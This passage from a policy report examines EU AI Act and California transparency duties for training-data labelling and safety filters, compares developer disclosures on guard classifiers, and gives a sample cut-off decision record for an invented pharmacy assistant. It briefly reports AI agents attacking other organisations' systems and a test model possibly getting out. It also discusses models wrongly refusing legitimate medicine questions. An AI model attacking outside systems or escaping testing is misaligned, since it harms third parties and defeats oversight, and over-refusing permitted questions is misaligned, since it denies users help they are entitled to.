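The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the documentation duty. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its standard form has five items that bear on labelling and filtering:

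| Item | What the provider describes | Suggested length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | Includes the methods and resources used to annotate data | 300 words | Authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing | 300 words | Authorities and companies that build on the model |
| Unsuitable data | Any methods for detecting illegal content and other unsuitable sources | 400 words | Authorities |
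| Bias | Any methods for addressing identifiable biases in the training data | 200 words | Authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made key design choices in training | 200 words | Authorities |

"Authorities" here means the Commission's AI Office and national regulators. They see an item only after the AI Office has requested it, and they must keep it confidential. The provider must update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

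The form has no item for the labelling rule, the cut-off or the error rates. A provider could truthfully write that contractors labelled text under a company policy and that a classifier removed what the policy prohibited. A regulator who read this would know that a harm threshold existed but not where it was set.

Companies that build on the model get less information, because the item on annotation isn't meant for them. The pharmacy in the example would see a general description of the data processing, but not how annotators had judged questions about medicines. It can ask for more if it needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider normally has 14 days to reply. If the model repeatedly refuses legitimate dosage questions, that seems a good reason to ask. This right wouldn't help a developer who had downloaded a dataset from a university,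 because the code covers only providers of models.

The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomes the item on annotation but proposes adding the names of the organisations that did the work and details of the people involved. That would at least let a regulator ask the vendor how much annotators are paid and how fast they have to work.

The public receives even less information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, and applies to open-source models too. A provider must disclose whether it used data that people labelled for it, and describe that data in a short narrative. It must also report training on another model's feedback, but not the use of models to clean data.

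The template requires a general description of measures against illegal content, such as keyword lists and classifiers, without details that would reveal trade secrets. This covers the removal of terrorist propaganda, but much of what a safety filter removes is legal. The requirement doesn't seem to cover removing published research on hepatitis viruses, for example, though a reader who relies on the model for medical information might care more about that removal. Providers may report other filtering in an optional field.

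### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sorainen, a law firm, reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedural rules for such cases on 20 July.

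The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other set, which also covered copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

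In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after their agents attacked other organisations' systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the Act to a model still in testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. None of these accounts mentions labelling rules or cut-offs. If the AI Office asks about monitoring, it could end up examining a company's classifiers, but its early priorities seem to lie elsewhere.

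Public summaries of training content don't make up for a missing record of the harm threshold. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded 38 summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab's project page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives larger counts of 80 summaries found and 46 models lacking one. The grades depend on the lab's own scoring method, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The grades measure how much a summary reveals about training data in general, so a summary could get an A without explaining the harm threshold.

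Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on models. An annotator could use these to report a false statement in a provider's documentation. The channels are less likely to help someone who thinks a labelling rule is too strict, because the Act doesn't set the threshold.

### California's laws

California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, barely covers data labelling. Enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Its thresholds are levels of model capability. A developer that relies on a data filter to reduce such a risk would probably have to describe that approach, but the law doesn't specify how to label text or choose a cut-off. It doesn't cover labelling rules for insults or ordinary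 medical questions.

AB 2013, a 2024 California law on training data, comes closer and isn't limited to frontier developers. It requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including the types of labels used, whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer could probably meet the label requirement by writing that the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

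### What developers publish

Because the law requires so little, most of what outsiders know comes from papers that developers chose to publish. The table compares disclosures about four systems.

| System | Labelling rule | Where the line is | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | A list of allowed and forbidden content | Set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of prompts | Share of live traffic flagged (0.05% for the newest version), but not how many flags were correct |
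| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Supplied by the user, with sample policies from OpenAI | In the wording of the policy, since the model returns a verdict | 46.3% of items right under every policy at once in an internal test |
| Qwen3Guard | Harm categories and three labels | A choice of strict or loose mode | F1 scores on public test sets |
| NVIDIA's Aegis guards | Harm categories and a "needs caution" label | A choice of two models | F1 scores on three test sets |

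Anthropic's figures are valuable because they are the only ones here from real use, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Anyone can rerun the tests behind the Qwen and NVIDIA scores, but those scores don't show how often the guards are wrong about a product's own users. None of the figures in the table shows whether some groups of users get more wrong refusals than others, which would matter most to the father with the paracetamol question.

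Some older papers were more open about how their data was annotated. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT. Kirk and colleagues note that Baidu's researchers gave detailed definitions for a chatbot, took the majority label from three annotators, and reported how often the annotators agreed, although agreement was low. Anthropic's red-teaming researchers stated that they had not defined "harmful". That admission is useful because other developers then know that the labels reflect many people's ideas of harm.

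Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A very detailed rule on weapons would help people word their requests to get around it, and a list of banned topics can itself be informative. These reasons apply much less to error rates, or to rules about insults and medicines. A developer could publish those and share the weapons rule only with regulators.

### A sample decision record

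Whatever a developer publishes, it needs an internal record that connects the separate decisions. The record below is for an invented company whose assistant answers questions about medicines. The company expects 1,000 of every 100,000 replies to be harmful and counts a miss as 19 times as bad as a wrong block. It compared three cut-offs, using error rates from its test set:

| Cut-off | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Weighted total |
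|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 120 | 495 | 2,775 |
| 0.12 | 60 | 990 | 2,130 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 2,970 | 3,540 |

The middle cut-off has the lowest total, and this holds for any ratio between about 8 and 66. The record includes a note that one person's estimate of the ratio fell outside that range.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Block replies that make it more likely that a medicine will seriously injure the user or anyone else |
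| Scope | English and Spanish replies in the pharmacy assistant; not for reuse in other products without new tests |
| Rule version | Medicines rule 3.1, 5 October 2026. Change from 3.0: exempts dose limits printed on a packet, unless the user has mentioned self-harm |
| Labels | 12 annotators from one vendor, three per reply, majority vote; two pharmacists decided questions of fact. Hourly pay with no quota; annotators could skip any item |
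| Error costs assumed | One miss is as bad as 19 wrong blocks. Proposed by the policy lead |
| Cut-off | 0.12. Chosen by the classifier team on separate data from the test set |
| Measured errors, all replies | Caught 376 of 400 harmful replies (94%); blocked 40 of 4,000 harmless ones (1.0%) |
| Measured errors, English | Caught 285 of 300 (95%); blocked 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Measured errors, Spanish | Caught 91 of 100 (91%, margin of error about 6 points); blocked 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |
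| Known weakness | Spanish speakers get twice as many wrong blocks. The classifier team will add 500 labelled Spanish replies by 15 December 2026 |
| Dissent on costs | The clinical safety lead put a miss at 100 wrong blocks, which would favour a cut-off of 0.05. Overruled because that would triple wrong blocks, many of them on questions from parents |
| Dissent on the rule | Four annotators objected that users in distress don't always mention self-harm. The policy lead kept the exemption and will review 200 such conversations |
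| Approver | Head of product safety, who can delay the release and change any entry above |
| Review date | 1 February 2027, or sooner if precision falls below 40% in two consecutive months, the rule changes or the company adds a language |
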